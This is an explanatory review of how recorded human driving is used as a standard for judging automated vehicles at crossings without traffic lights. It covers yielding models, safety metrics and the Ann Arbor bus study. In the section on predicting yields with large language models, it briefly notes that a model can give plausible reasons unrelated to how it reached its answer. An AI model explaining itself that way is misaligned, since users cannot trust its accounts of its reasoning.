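# Naturalistic driving data as the human standard for judging automated vehicles at unsignalized crossings

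## What it means to compare an automated vehicle with recorded human drivers

In an automated vehicle (AV), software does all the driving, at least under stated conditions. On city streets, AVs often come to unsignalized crossings, which are crosswalks and intersections with no traffic light. Road users there have to settle among themselves who goes first. To judge how well an AV handles these crossings, researchers usually compare it with human drivers, whose behavior they study in recordings of ordinary traffic.

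A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a two-lane street is 30 m from a British zebra crossing, which has stripes but no traffic light. A pedestrian stands at the kerb on the opposite side of the road from the car's lane. If she steps off now and walks at 1.5 m/s, she reaches the car's lane after 2.3 s and clears it after 4.7 s. At its present speed, the car reaches the crossing in 3 s. A driver who takes a full second to react still has 20 m in which to stop, which requires braking at about 2.5 m/s², well short of an emergency stop. The driver can therefore let her cross, but may not do so.

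The law gives only part of the answer. Under Rule H2 in The Highway Code's *Introduction*, British drivers "should" give way to someone waiting at a zebra crossing and "MUST" give way to someone on it. Only ignoring a "MUST" is in itself a criminal offence, though a court may count ignoring a "should" as evidence of liability. The driver's duty can therefore change within those 3 seconds, when the pedestrian steps onto the road, and she may be waiting to see what the car does before she moves.

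Drivers often don't follow the law on stopping for pedestrians. In Minnesota, a driver must stop for a pedestrian who is crossing in a marked crosswalk or at an intersection without one (*169.21 Pedestrian*, Minnesota Statutes, 2025). Li, Klavins and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Built Environment Factors Influencing Driver Yielding Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, filmed 18 such intersections in the state. Drivers yielded, meaning that they slowed or stopped so that the pedestrian could cross first, in 40.38% of 3,314 encounters. The rate ranged from zero at two sites, which had only 20 and 46 encounters, to 70.36% at the best site.

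The University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies (CTS), in *Lowering speeds, adding signs could encourage yielding for pedestrians*, concludes that many drivers disregard the law. That is probably right, but the 60% of encounters in which drivers did not yield were not all violations. The statute protects a person who is already crossing, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* that the non-yielding encounters include those in which the pedestrian waited for the car to pass. Pedestrians are also hard to predict. CTS reports that more than 35% of them kept waiting even after a gap in the traffic had opened.

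At an unsignalized crossing, an AV can endanger a pedestrian by pushing through or hold up the traffic behind it by hesitating too much. Chen, Zhao and Peng (2017), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings*, call for a driving strategy that avoids both, and they point out that a car can pass a standard emergency-braking test while being far too timid for real traffic. Timidity can also be dangerous. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, retell the case of an extremely cautious driver who had four accidents in four years. She was legally at fault in none of them, and in three another vehicle hit her from behind. This is an anecdote about one driver, but extreme caution could plausibly lead to rear-end collisions.

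The same software can be both overcautious and unsafe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. When a pedestrian used a crosswalk, the system never hit anyone, but in 71% of cases it waited for several seconds after the pedestrian had crossed. When the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, 79% of cases ended in a collision.

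### Where the recordings come from

Naturalistic driving data are recordings of ordinary traffic in which nobody tells road users how to drive or walk. Rasouli and Tsotsos contrast them with scripted observation, where an experimenter has someone step into the road and watches how drivers respond. People may still behave differently if they notice a camera. In studies with cameras inside the car, that effect seems to wear off after 10 to 15 minutes, and researchers usually discard the start of each recording.

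Cameras overlooking a crossing record every driver who passes. Li and colleagues recorded in daylight with pole-mounted cameras for one to two weeks per site, and a single trained person coded each encounter by hand. Drones give a clearer view from above. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) describes the German inD drone recordings, which cover four unsignalized intersections in Aachen and 13,599 road users, with positions accurate to about 10 cm. The recordings total only about 10 hours of traffic. Batteries and wind limit what a drone can do, as Salah, Li and Wang (2026) note in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, and distances are hard to calculate from the flat images of cheap fixed cameras. Salah and colleagues add that tracking software tends to lose road users, or confuse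 one with another, where two of them are working out who goes first, so a recording that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate for the interactions being studied.

Instrumented vehicles are ordinary vehicles with human drivers and added sensors, such as the university buses that Chen and colleagues used in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Such a vehicle records the same driver through many encounters and collects more data the farther it drives. But it records only where it can drive, so its data favour conventional roads over shared spaces, according to *A Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (2026).

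The third source is AV developers' own sensor logs. The cameras and laser scanners on their test cars also record nearby human drivers. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 episodes of one car cutting in ahead of another from Argoverse 2, a public collection of these logs. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026) prefer drone footage because other vehicles can block the view of a sensor mounted on a car. They run a large drone collection, so they have a stake in the comparison, but their objection is sound.

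### Measuring how close it was

Crashes are too rare for a few weeks of video to contain many, so researchers measure how close road users came to crashing. The two most common measures are both in seconds and are easy to confuse.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and path. Michelaraki, Orfanou and colleagues give the usual formula, distance divided by relative speed, in *Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking*. Suppose the pedestrian at the zebra steps off when the car is 30 m away and travelling at 10 m/s. The car arrives 3 s later, when she is a metre into its lane, and hits her. The TTC when she steps off is therefore 30 m ÷ 10 m/s = 3.0 s.

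Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between the first road user leaving the shared space and the second entering it. Suppose a driver brakes almost to a halt for a pedestrian, who clears the lane at 4.7 s, and the car's front bumper enters the crossing at 6.7 s. The PET is 2.0 s.

In one example, a pedestrian starts from the near kerb and the driver does not brake. She leaves the car's lane after 2.3 s, and the car comes through at 3.0 s. They were never on a collision course, so there is no time-to-collision (TTC), but the post-encroachment time (PET) is a worryingly short 0.7 s. Studies of crossings therefore rely heavily on PET. However, it can't be measured until the second road user has arrived, so it can't serve as a warning during the same encounter, as Salah and colleagues stress. TTC can be calculated during the encounter, but the simple version assumes one car following another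 along a line. For crossing paths, an analyst has to predict where the outlines of both road users will be and find the earliest moment at which they overlap.

Some published PETs are predictions. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025) divided the vehicle's distance by its speed, both measured when the pedestrian left its path. In the near-kerb example, this gives 6.7 m ÷ 10 m/s, again 0.7 s. The prediction matches the measured PET only if the vehicle then holds its speed.

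Neither TTC nor PET has a fixed line between safe and dangerous. A TTC threshold of 1.5 s dates from the 1980s, and the 3.0 s at the zebra would not count as dangerous by that standard. Michelaraki and colleagues also list a threshold by which a pedestrian is at high risk at 3.6 s or less. They find such inconsistency throughout the literature and suspect that many thresholds hold only for the traffic that produced them. A long PET is also ambiguous, because it can result from a considerate driver or from an AV that has failed to notice that the road is clear.

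### From recording to verdict

A full comparison has five steps, and each of them adds an assumption.

Researchers who record drivers for this comparison assume that those drivers represent the ones the AV will replace or meet. The choice of site affects whether that assumption holds. The Minnesota investigators wanted enough pedestrians to study but avoided places with unusually many, such as college campuses, according to the state transport department's summary, *Understanding Factors That Influence Driver Yielding to Pedestrians* (MnDOT, 2024). The Ann Arbor data come from a crossing on a university campus. Both groups had sensible reasons for their choices, but there is no reason to expect the same drivers or habits in the two datasets.

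The analyst must also choose which variables to compare. Chen and colleagues reduced each encounter to four numbers describing distance, timing and the two speeds, and treated the paths of vehicle and pedestrian as straight lines at right angles. This leaves out everything else, such as a wave of the hand, a glance or a pram. The analyst has to assume that the omitted details rarely, if ever, changed who went first.

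The third step is to fit a model, a set of equations that predicts what a human driver would do for given values of those variables. Researchers can apply a model to situations that nobody filmed, which makes it useful but also risky. Li and colleagues logged 16 close calls in their 3,314 encounters. A model fitted to data like these is based almost entirely on routine driving, so a researcher who uses it to predict what a human would do in a near-crash is assuming that the pattern from routine encounters still holds.

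Then the AV and the human model face the same situations. No encounter on a real street happens twice, so this step usually takes place in simulation, where Chen and colleagues could run every trial once with the AV and once with the modelled driver against the same pedestrian. This assumes that the simulated pedestrian reacts to each vehicle as a person would. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, find that popular simulators typically move the surrounding traffic by simple rules or replay recorded movements, and that neither method captures how road users respond to each other. In a replay at a zebra crossing, a pedestrian who waited because the recorded driver sped on will also wait in front of an AV that has stopped for her, delaying the AV through no fault of its own.

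The last step compares the results on safety and delay. Chen and colleagues propose that an acceptable AV stay within one limit on crash rate and another on passing time. Whoever sets these limits has to decide how many seconds of delay a given reduction in risk is worth, because traffic video doesn't contain that number.

### Three meanings of "the human standard"

Even a flawless chain of this kind leaves open what "as good as a human" means. Researchers use the phrase for what recorded drivers did on average, for the range of what they did, and for what a "competent and careful" driver, in the wording of UN vehicle rules, ought to do. Zhang and colleagues use all three meanings. They want a model of human driving to supply typical values and to show whether an AV falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of human behaviour, and they present the same model as an improvement on existing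 models of the careful and competent driver. In their discussion of travel times, the target shifts within a few lines from the standard human driver to the expert one.

An AV can match the average speed of human drivers and still drive like few of them. In the Minnesota data, Yang and colleagues report a mean speed of 10.0 mph for drivers who yielded and 27.3 mph for those who did not. Weighting these means by the number of drivers in each group gives an overall mean of about 20 mph. But three quarters of the yielding drivers were going no faster than 12.6 mph, and three quarters of the others were going at least 22.9 mph, so an AV that approached every crosswalk at 20 mph would resemble few drivers in either group.

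At the zebra crossing, the three standards can contradict one another. Suppose researchers film 100 drivers in the opening scene (the figures are invented). Sixty drive on while the pedestrian waits, and the other forty stop for her. Those who stop enter the crossing an average of 2 s after she has cleared the lane, nearly all of them between 1 and 4 s after.

An AV that drives on does what most of the recorded drivers did, so it meets the average standard and is comfortably within the recorded range. It fails the careful-driver standard, because a careful driver who could stop with moderate braking would have stopped. A second AV always stops and sets off again after 3.5 s. It loses 1.5 s each time compared with the average yielding driver, but it is still within the range and meets the careful-driver standard.

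The range is the most lenient standard in this example, but an AV can still fail it by driving well. At the two Minnesota intersections where no driver yielded, an AV that stopped for a pedestrian would have been outside the range of recorded behavior, even though state law requires drivers to stop once the pedestrian is crossing.

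## How driver yielding is modelled from traffic recordings

Most models of yielding start from a yes-or-no record of whether each driver let the pedestrian cross. These models estimate the probability that a driver yields under given conditions but do not describe how the driver brakes, so some researchers take only the drivers who slowed down and model how long they took to do so. Either kind of model can supply a human baseline, which is the measured or modelled human behaviour with which an automated vehicle is compared. The baseline's usefulness depends heavily on what the researchers measured and when.

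### Yield or no yield

The standard tool for a yes-or-no outcome is the logit model, also known as logistic regression. It first combines the circumstances of an encounter into a score:

Y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is something the researchers measured, such as the number of lanes, and each β is a weight. The score can be any number, positive or negative, so a second formula turns it into a probability of yielding between 0 and 1:

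p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Y))

A score of 0 means an even chance of yielding, 2 means an 88% chance and −2 means a 12% chance. Software finds the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable. If p is the probability of yielding and β is the weight on an input x, raising x by one unit multiplies the odds of yielding, p / (1 − p), by e^β.

Malenje, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China*, fitted a logit model to drone video of 13 crosswalks that lie between intersections. They had 11,860 observations and considered six factors: the time gap to the oncoming vehicle, the number of lanes, the number of people waiting, whether those people stood at the kerb or on the median, whether traffic ran one way or both ways, and whether the street had an "e-Police" camera that records violations. Traffic direction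 had no statistically significant effect, so they dropped it. The score is then

Y = 1.291 + 2.937G − 8.462L + 0.730W + 3.008P + 11.913E

where G is the gap in seconds, L the number of lanes and W the number of people waiting. P is 1 if they are on the median and 0 if they are at the kerb, and E is 1 if there is a camera and 0 if there is not.

Suppose one pedestrian is waiting at the kerb of a two-lane street with no camera, and the next car is 5 s away. The score is 1.291 + 14.685 − 16.924 + 0.730 = −0.218. The probability that the driver yields is 1 / (1 + e^0.218), or about 45%.

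That probability rises from 4% when the car is 4 s away to 94% when it is 6 s away. Adding a camera to this crossing matters even more, raising the probability at 5 s from 45% to 99.999%. Real drivers are unlikely to be that predictable. Cameras and lane counts don't vary within a site, so the weights for both depend on comparisons among 13 streets, however many drivers pass along each. Six of the streets had cameras and seven did not, and the camera's weight may well include the effects of other differences between them.

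Malenje and colleagues fitted the weights to three quarters of their observations and tested the model on the remaining 2,965. It predicted 2,844 of them (95.9%) correctly. Always guessing "yield" would have been right in 74% of the test cases. The model does much better, but some of its success may come from how the investigators counted yields. One of the sample records they print is a yield with a gap of 13.35 s on a three-lane road. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s crosses three ordinary lanes in about 7 s, so she would have reached the far side long before the car arrived, whatever its driver did. The investigators suggest that yielding is more common at long gaps because the pedestrian may already be crossing when the vehicle approaches. In such cases the model predicts whether the pedestrian had enough time to cross, which is easier than predicting whether a driver will give way.

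Anyone who uses the equation also needs to know which lanes to count. Malenje and colleagues first define the lane variable, L, as the number of lanes on the road segment and later as the number in one direction. In the zebra-crossing example, the car was 3 s away on a street with one lane each way. The model gives that driver a 91% chance of yielding if L counts the lanes in one direction (L = 1), but a 0.2% chance if it counts the lanes in both (L = 2).

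Some drivers fail to yield because they cannot stop in time. Malenje and colleagues, citing several earlier studies including Schroeder and Rouphail's 2011 work on US crosswalks, note that a driver can yield only if the car's speed and distance allow it at a tolerable rate of braking. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the crossing, a driver who takes a second to react has 5 m left and would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. A logit model fitted to all drivers therefore groups drivers who were unable to stop with those who chose not to.

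The Shanghai equation deals with this only in part, because it includes the time gap but not the speed. At a gap of 3 s, it gives the same probability of yielding for a driver doing 5 m/s as for one doing 15 m/s. With a one-second reaction, the slower driver can stop by braking at 1.25 m/s², while the faster one needs 3.75 m/s².

### Eighteen intersections in Minnesota

Li and colleagues included vehicle speed in their logit model of the Minnesota encounters. They recorded more than 50 variables for each encounter and selected seven with a stepwise procedure, which adds and removes variables according to how much they improve the fit. Besides speed, the selected variables were whether a driver coming the other way yielded, the width of the crossing, the distance to the nearest park, the distance to the nearest school, the presence of restaurants or bars, and the presence of parking lots.

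Speed was by far the strongest predictor of yielding, with each additional mile per hour lowering the odds by 21%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of stopping from a higher speed, which must be part of the reason. But they calculated speed by timing each vehicle between two known points at the intersection, and a yielding driver has usually slowed down by then. The measured speed is therefore partly a result of yielding. Testing whether faster drivers yield less would require measuring their speed farther back, before they react to the pedestrian.

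Some of the other weights are hard to believe. In the model, each extra foot of crossing width is associated with 10% higher odds of yielding. But according to the transport-planning magazine InTransition, the state's own report on the Minnesota recordings, *Guidelines for safer pedestrian crossings* (2023), found less yielding on wider and multi-lane roads. In Shanghai, too, drivers yielded much less where there were more lanes. Yang and colleagues, however, say the positive weight for width agrees with Schroeder and Rouphail's results.

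The weight for oncoming traffic has a similar problem. In the raw data, drivers yielded 75% of the time when an oncoming driver had yielded and 3% of the time when the oncoming driver had not. In the regression, however, a yield by the oncoming driver lowers the odds of yielding by about 80%. Li and colleagues suggest that drivers may think the oncoming driver has already taken care of the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues prefer the regression to the raw percentages because it holds the other variables fixed. That is generally a good reason, but one of those variables here is the car's speed, which already reflects whether its driver is yielding. Once the model accounts for a car moving at 5 mph, the oncoming driver's behaviour adds little information, and its weight could easily take the wrong sign.

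The distance to a park has a weight of −4.09 per mile, so being a mile closer would multiply the odds of yielding by 60. That figure extrapolates beyond the data, because every site was within 0.53 miles of a park.

Two of the 18 intersections supplied 45% of the encounters and, as calculated from the published rates, about 77% of the yields. Drivers yielded in only about 17% of encounters at the other sixteen combined, compared with 40% overall. Li and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and say it may explain some of the large standard errors.

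The model correctly predicted whether the driver would yield in 88% of a held-out random fifth of the encounters. Always guessing "no yield" would have been right 56% of the time. More elaborate methods were barely more accurate, with a neural network reaching 89%.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues gave the same task to four large language models. Each prompt described the encounter in words, summarized the regression's findings, and provided a sequence of reasoning steps and two worked examples. OpenAI's two GPT models could also accept an image of the intersection. The table's third column gives the share of actual yields that each model correctly predicted, and the fourth gives the share of its predicted yields that were right.

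| Model | Accuracy | Yields caught | Predicted yields that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 92.4% | 88.0% |
| Logistic regression | 88.1% | 90.7% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 73.4% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 90.7% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.2% | 38.0% | 87.4% |

Only GPT-4o beat the regression, and it had been given the regression's findings. The percentages correspond to a test set of 537 encounters, so its lead is 16 encounters, which could be luck. All four language models have since been superseded, and newer ones might do better, but they would still be given a speed that reveals much of the outcome. Yang and colleagues removed some variables that might reveal the outcome but kept speed, and in their worked example the low speed of 6.1 mph is the first reason for predicting a yield.

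Yang and colleagues also argue that GPT-4o is easier to interpret than a regression because it explains each prediction in ordinary language. The explanations are easier to read, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer, whereas anyone can recompute a logit prediction from its weights. For a standard that an AV might fail, being able to recompute the prediction seems more important. The language models were also too slow for an encounter like the zebra-crossing example, where the driver had 3 s. GPT-4o took about 7 s per prediction and DeepSeek-R1 took 210 s.

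### How long a yielding driver brakes

A driver who slows gradually from 40 m away and one who brakes hard at the last moment both yield, but they can leave the pedestrian with very different impressions. In a logit model, both count as the same outcome. Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Naturalistic Yielding Behavior of Drivers at an Unsignalized Intersection*, instead modelled the time a driver takes to slow from the highest speed on the approach to the lowest speed before the crossing. They used about four hours of the inD drone recordings, from a single intersection in Aachen with a zebra crossing beside it.

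Drivers slow down for an intersection even when nobody is crossing, so Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal included 211 approaches with no other road user. They compared these with 63 approaches where the driver yielded to a pedestrian and 9 where the driver yielded to a cyclist. The figures below are averages.

| | Approaches | Speed when braking began | Lowest speed | Deceleration | Braking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
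| No interaction | 211 | 8.53 m/s | 5.26 m/s | 0.75 m/s² | 4.59 s |
| Pedestrian | 63 | 7.96 m/s | 1.29 m/s | 0.88 m/s² | 7.15 s |
| Cyclist | 9 | 6.39 m/s | 2.19 m/s | 0.48 m/s² | 8.00 s |

Drivers who yielded to a pedestrian slowed almost to a standstill. They took one and a half times as long to slow down as drivers with a clear road, but did not brake much harder.

Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal analysed the times with survival analysis, which models the time until an event, in this case the moment when the car reaches its lowest speed. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event takes longer than t seconds. After 6 s, about 65% of the drivers yielding to pedestrians were still slowing down, compared with fewer than 15% of those who met nobody. Every approach in the sample has a lowest speed, so the analysis did not have to account for drivers who had not reached the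 event by the end of the study.

The version they chose is called an accelerated failure time model:

ln T = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ + σε

T is the braking time, the x's are the circumstances, ε is random variation between drivers, and σ sets the size of that variation. Because the equation gives the logarithm of the time, each circumstance multiplies the time instead of adding seconds to it. They found a weight of 0.22 for drivers turning left, which means that braking takes e^0.22 = 1.25 times as long. Of the five distributions they tried for braking times, the log-logistic fitted best. It has a long tail for the few drivers who take far longer than the rest.

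The weight for yielding to a pedestrian is −0.151, and e^(−0.151) is 0.86. The model therefore predicts that braking for a pedestrian takes 14% less time than braking for an empty intersection, if the lowest speed, deceleration and distances from the crossing are the same. Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal interpret the weight in the opposite direction and conclude that pedestrians lengthen the braking time from 4.48 s to 5.2 s. In the raw averages, pedestrians lengthen it by more than that. Drivers who yield to pedestrians reach a much lower speed, and the model attributes the extra time to that speed instead of to the pedestrian.

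This choice of inputs also makes the good fit less impressive. A car's braking time is roughly the speed it loses divided by its deceleration. Dividing the averages in the table gives 4.4 s, 7.6 s and 8.8 s, which are close to the measured times without any survival model. The equation also can't predict what a driver is about to do, because the lowest speed and average deceleration are known only after the braking is over. For judging an AV, the plain survival curves are probably more useful. If an AV regularly finished slowing for pedestrians within 3 s, the curves would show that few people in Aachen brake like that.

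The nine cyclist cases support almost no conclusion. Their average braking time is 0.85 s longer than for pedestrians, but across nine drivers that adds up to less than 8 s, so one very slow driver could account for it. In the model, the weight for cyclists is −0.002 with a standard error of 0.069. With the other inputs fixed, the 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 13% less braking time than with no interaction to 14% more. Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal interpret this as drivers treating cyclists no differently, although they add that a larger sample could change the result. The data show only that any effect is too small or too variable to detect with nine cases.

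The researchers did not add cases from other locations, so that all the drivers in the sample would face the same road. This was reasonable, but it means the baseline describes only one zebra crossing. It also includes only drivers who yielded, so an AV that never stopped for anyone could not be compared with it.

### What the driver saw and expected

A camera above the road can't show where a driver was looking or what the driver thought the pedestrian would do. To study both, researchers put cameras in the car.

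UDRIVE was a European project that fitted private cars with seven cameras and recorded their owners' ordinary driving between 2015 and 2017. Another camera, with pedestrian-detection software, flagged every moment when the estimated time to collision with a pedestrian fell below 2 s, but it did not warn the driver. Varotto, Srinivasan Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What factors influence driver behaviour characteristics when pedestrians cross the road?*, searched the records of 89 drivers in France and the UK, who had covered about 401,000 km. They kept only encounters in which the car was heading straight for a crossing pedestrian. This left 69 encounters involving 28 drivers, or one for every 5,800 km. The driver had a green light in 12 of these, so not all of them are unsignalized.

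Naturalistic driving data can capture details that rarely appear in roadside data, such as a pedestrian's glances and age group. With other factors held equal, drivers braked about 80% harder when the pedestrian had glanced at the car, and about 70% harder for children, teenagers and elderly people. Perhaps a glance makes it clearer to the driver that the person means to cross. Each of these estimates is based on only seven encounters.

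Varotto and colleagues had hoped to learn about distraction, which earlier in-car research had linked to near-crashes with pedestrians. But in 68 of the 69 encounters the driver had looked towards the pedestrian in the preceding 5 s, and only two drivers had been doing something else, such as using a phone. The one driver who had not looked braked hardest, at 6.49 m/s², as one would expect of a distracted driver, but this is a single case.

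The software selected only encounters that came within 2 s of a collision, so the sample leaves out many of the most considerate drivers, who see a pedestrian early and ease off. This limits what the sample can show about normal yielding. Even so, most of the selected encounters were not severe. Nearly 70% went below the usual 1.5 s threshold, but the hardest braking in a typical encounter was only 1.5 m/s². The encounters mostly involved a slow car close to a pedestrian, with the driver already braking when the software flagged them.

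In *How Do Human-Driven Vehicles Avoid Pedestrians in Interactive Environments?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to measure what drivers expected pedestrians to do. Ten staff and students drove an instrumented car around the campus of Xihua University in China. Each driver then watched the video and used a joystick to rate continuously, from 0% to 100%, how likely the pedestrian had seemed to cross. Sun and colleagues kept 98 of 1,274 encounters, those that involved a single pedestrian away from intersections, traffic lights and speed bumps.

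In 38 of the 98 encounters the driver did not slow down, and the joystick ratings help to explain why. One driver held 27 km/h at a TTC of 3.71 s because the pedestrian was standing at the roadside making a phone call, and the driver rated the chance of crossing at 0%. In another encounter the TTC was only slightly shorter, at 3.24 s, but the pedestrian had stepped out from behind a parked car. That driver's rating jumped to 100%, and the driver slowed from 25 km/h to 5 km/h. A model based on TTC alone would treat these two situations as nearly the same.

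Expectations also changed during an encounter. One driver began to brake gently as the rating rose to about 75%. The pedestrian then looked round, noticed the car and gave up on crossing. The rating fell to 30%, and the driver sped up again. A yes-or-no record of who went first would not show these changes.

A weakness of the ratings is that the drivers gave them after the event, when someone who remembers a pedestrian stepping out may well recall having expected it. The driving may also not have been entirely natural, because a co-driver and a safety instructor were in the car, although Sun and colleagues did not tell the drivers what the test was for. None of the ten drivers had been in an accident with a pedestrian in the previous three years, so they may be more careful than average.

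In-car studies record more about each driver than roadside video does, but they cover fewer drivers. Using roadside video, Li and colleagues could film thousands of drivers in Minnesota but knew almost nothing about any of them. Varotto and colleagues' in-car study recorded where each driver was looking, but it included only 28 drivers, who had agreed to be filmed, and only daylight encounters, because the detection camera needed daylight.

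### Two drivers who respond to each other

The yielding models described so far take the pedestrian's behaviour as given and model only the driver's decision. When two cars meet at an unsignalized intersection, each driver reacts to the other, and researchers often model this as a game. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does so for two unsignalized intersections in INTERACTION, a public collection of recorded traffic. Each modelled driver accelerates and steers to keep a total penalty low. The penalty rises if the car ends far from its destination, changes its controls abruptly, departs from its usual speed or gets close to another car, especially while the distance is shrinking. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. In symbols,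 Jᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≤ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*), where Jᵢ is driver i's penalty, πᵢ* is that driver's equilibrium plan, π₋ᵢ* is everyone else's and πᵢ is any alternative. The training procedure approaches this equilibrium by improving one driver's plan at a time while the others stay fixed. It also learns separate weights for each driver from the recordings, so the model can represent both pushy and patient people, whereas the Shanghai and Minnesota equations use one set of weights for everybody. However, an equilibrium assumes that the drivers have anticipated each other correctly. This is often untrue in a near-crash, so the model may be least realistic in the encounters that matter most for safety.

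### Away from the recorded sites

Researchers tested the Shanghai and Minnesota models on encounters set aside from the same streets they had used for fitting. This makes the test easier than it sounds, because knowing the site already helps predict the outcome. Based on the published yielding rates, always guessing the more common outcome at each Minnesota intersection would be right about 78% of the time. The regression's 88% is better, but five of its seven inputs describe the site, so it can use much of the same information. At an intersection outside the 18 studied, that information might be useless, or misleading if the new site had restaurants and a nearby park but drivers who never stopped.

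A harder test would be to fit the model to seventeen of the intersections and see how well it predicts the eighteenth. Yang and colleagues report separate scores for each site, but data from those same sites also went into the regression and the summary in the prompts. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other regions.

Varotto and colleagues tested their models on new places by fitting them to drivers in France or the UK and predicting the behaviour of drivers in the other country. One model predicted how hard drivers braked, and the other predicted the shortest time in which the car would have reached the pedestrian's path. In the new country, the timing model's errors were only 4% to 5% smaller than those from always guessing the average. The braking model did better, with errors 15% smaller in France and 27% smaller in the UK, but one of its inputs is how hard the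 driver was already braking at the start. Varotto and colleagues consider both models useful for predicting drivers in another country. That seems generous for the timing model, although 12 British encounters are too few for a firm conclusion either way.

Even a model that predicted drivers well everywhere would not necessarily be a sound standard for an AV. In the Shanghai example, the pedestrian at the kerb has the right of way with or without a police camera, but the model predicts that a driver 5 s away has a 45% chance of yielding without the camera and is nearly certain to yield with it. If both predictions are accurate, a developer who wants an AV to yield as human drivers do must still decide whether to copy the drivers who think they are being watched or the ones who do not, and more accurate predictions would not help with that decision.

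## The Ann Arbor bus study: a human model as the comparison standard

In 2017, Chen and colleagues turned recordings of bus drivers at a crosswalk into a statistical model. They then tested an automated driving strategy and the modelled human driver against the same simulated pedestrians. The automated strategy took about 70% as long as the modelled driver and hit no pedestrians. Both results are correct for the simulation as they set it up, but reworking their equations by hand suggests that the results largely follow from that setup.

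### Three buses at one crosswalk

The University of Michigan runs 12 bus routes in Ann Arbor, which carry about 7.2 million passengers a year. Three of its buses had a MobilEye, a camera unit that recognises pedestrians and measures their position relative to the vehicle. A GPS unit logged each bus's position, and the bus's own electronics supplied its speed and rate of turn. Chen and colleagues studied a single unsignalized crossing with heavy foot traffic near the Central Campus Transit Center. They collected 2,973 valid passes with pedestrians present, which they believed was the largest set of vehicle-pedestrian interactions yet recorded.

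The study does not report how many drivers made those passes. Bus drivers are professionals, and they often carry standing passengers who would fall if the bus braked hard. Near a transit centre, a bus may also be moving slowly because it has just left a stop or is about to reach one. For these reasons, we would expect bus drivers to drive more slowly than car drivers, but the study has no car drivers for comparison. The recordings also cover only one period, and drivers in Ann Arbor later changed how they treat pedestrians.

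Tablet warnings may also have prompted some drivers to brake. The three buses belonged to the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a trial of vehicles that exchange safety messages by radio. According to METRO Magazine, engineers on that trial fitted three University of Michigan buses, probably the same three, with a tablet that shows the driver warning images and plays warning sounds. U.S. DOT's *Performance of transit-specific connected vehicle safety applications in Safety Model Deployment* (2015) reports in its summary that the system needed more precise positioning and better pedestrian detection, so some warnings may have been false. Chen and colleagues do not mention any warnings, which could have affected an unknown number of the 2,973 passes.

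### Four variables

The model has four variables: the distance R from the bus to the crossing, the bus's speed v, the pedestrian's walking speed vₚ, and a quantity called the time advantage:

T_adv = |TTC − L / vₚ|

L is the pedestrian's sideways distance from the path of the bus, so L / vₚ is the time she needs to reach that path. TTC here must mean R / v, the time the bus needs to reach the crossing at its current speed, whether or not the two would collide.

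Chen and colleagues' verbal definition of time advantage matches that of predicted PET, but their formula subtracts one arrival time from the other and leaves out the time that the first road user spends in the shared space. In the zebra-crossing example, the car arrives after 3.0 s, and a pedestrian from the opposite kerb reaches the middle of its lane after 3.5 s. The formula gives a time advantage of 0.5 s, which would suggest a near miss, even though the car hits the pedestrian.

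Taking the absolute value also removes the information about who went first. A time advantage of 2 s can describe a bus that passes before the pedestrian or one that lets her cross first. The model therefore has no variable for yielding, which is the decision the logit models were designed to predict.

For statistical convenience, the investigators fitted 1/R and 1/T_adv instead of R and T_adv. Taking reciprocals spreads out the values for close encounters. A drop in R from 10 m to 5 m raises 1/R by 0.1, while a drop from 30 m to 25 m raises it by less than 0.007.

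They decided against a more detailed pedestrian model from earlier research because it needs information such as age and gender, which an approaching vehicle could not yet detect. That is a good reason to keep age out of the AV's inputs, but a weaker one for leaving it out of the simulated pedestrians, because a simulator can include old people who walk slowly without giving the AV their ages.

### A mixture of ten bell curves

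A single bell curve would be a poor description of a crosswalk where some buses crawl and others drive straight through. Chen and colleagues instead used a Gaussian mixture, which adds several bell curves together:

f(y) = π₁f₁(y) + π₂f₂(y) + … + π₁₀f₁₀(y)

Here y stands for the four variables together. Each f is a four-dimensional bell curve with its own centre, spread and correlations, and each π is that curve's weight. The weights add up to 1. The investigators also truncated the curves at the limits of the possible values, because an ordinary bell curve gives some probability to negative speeds.

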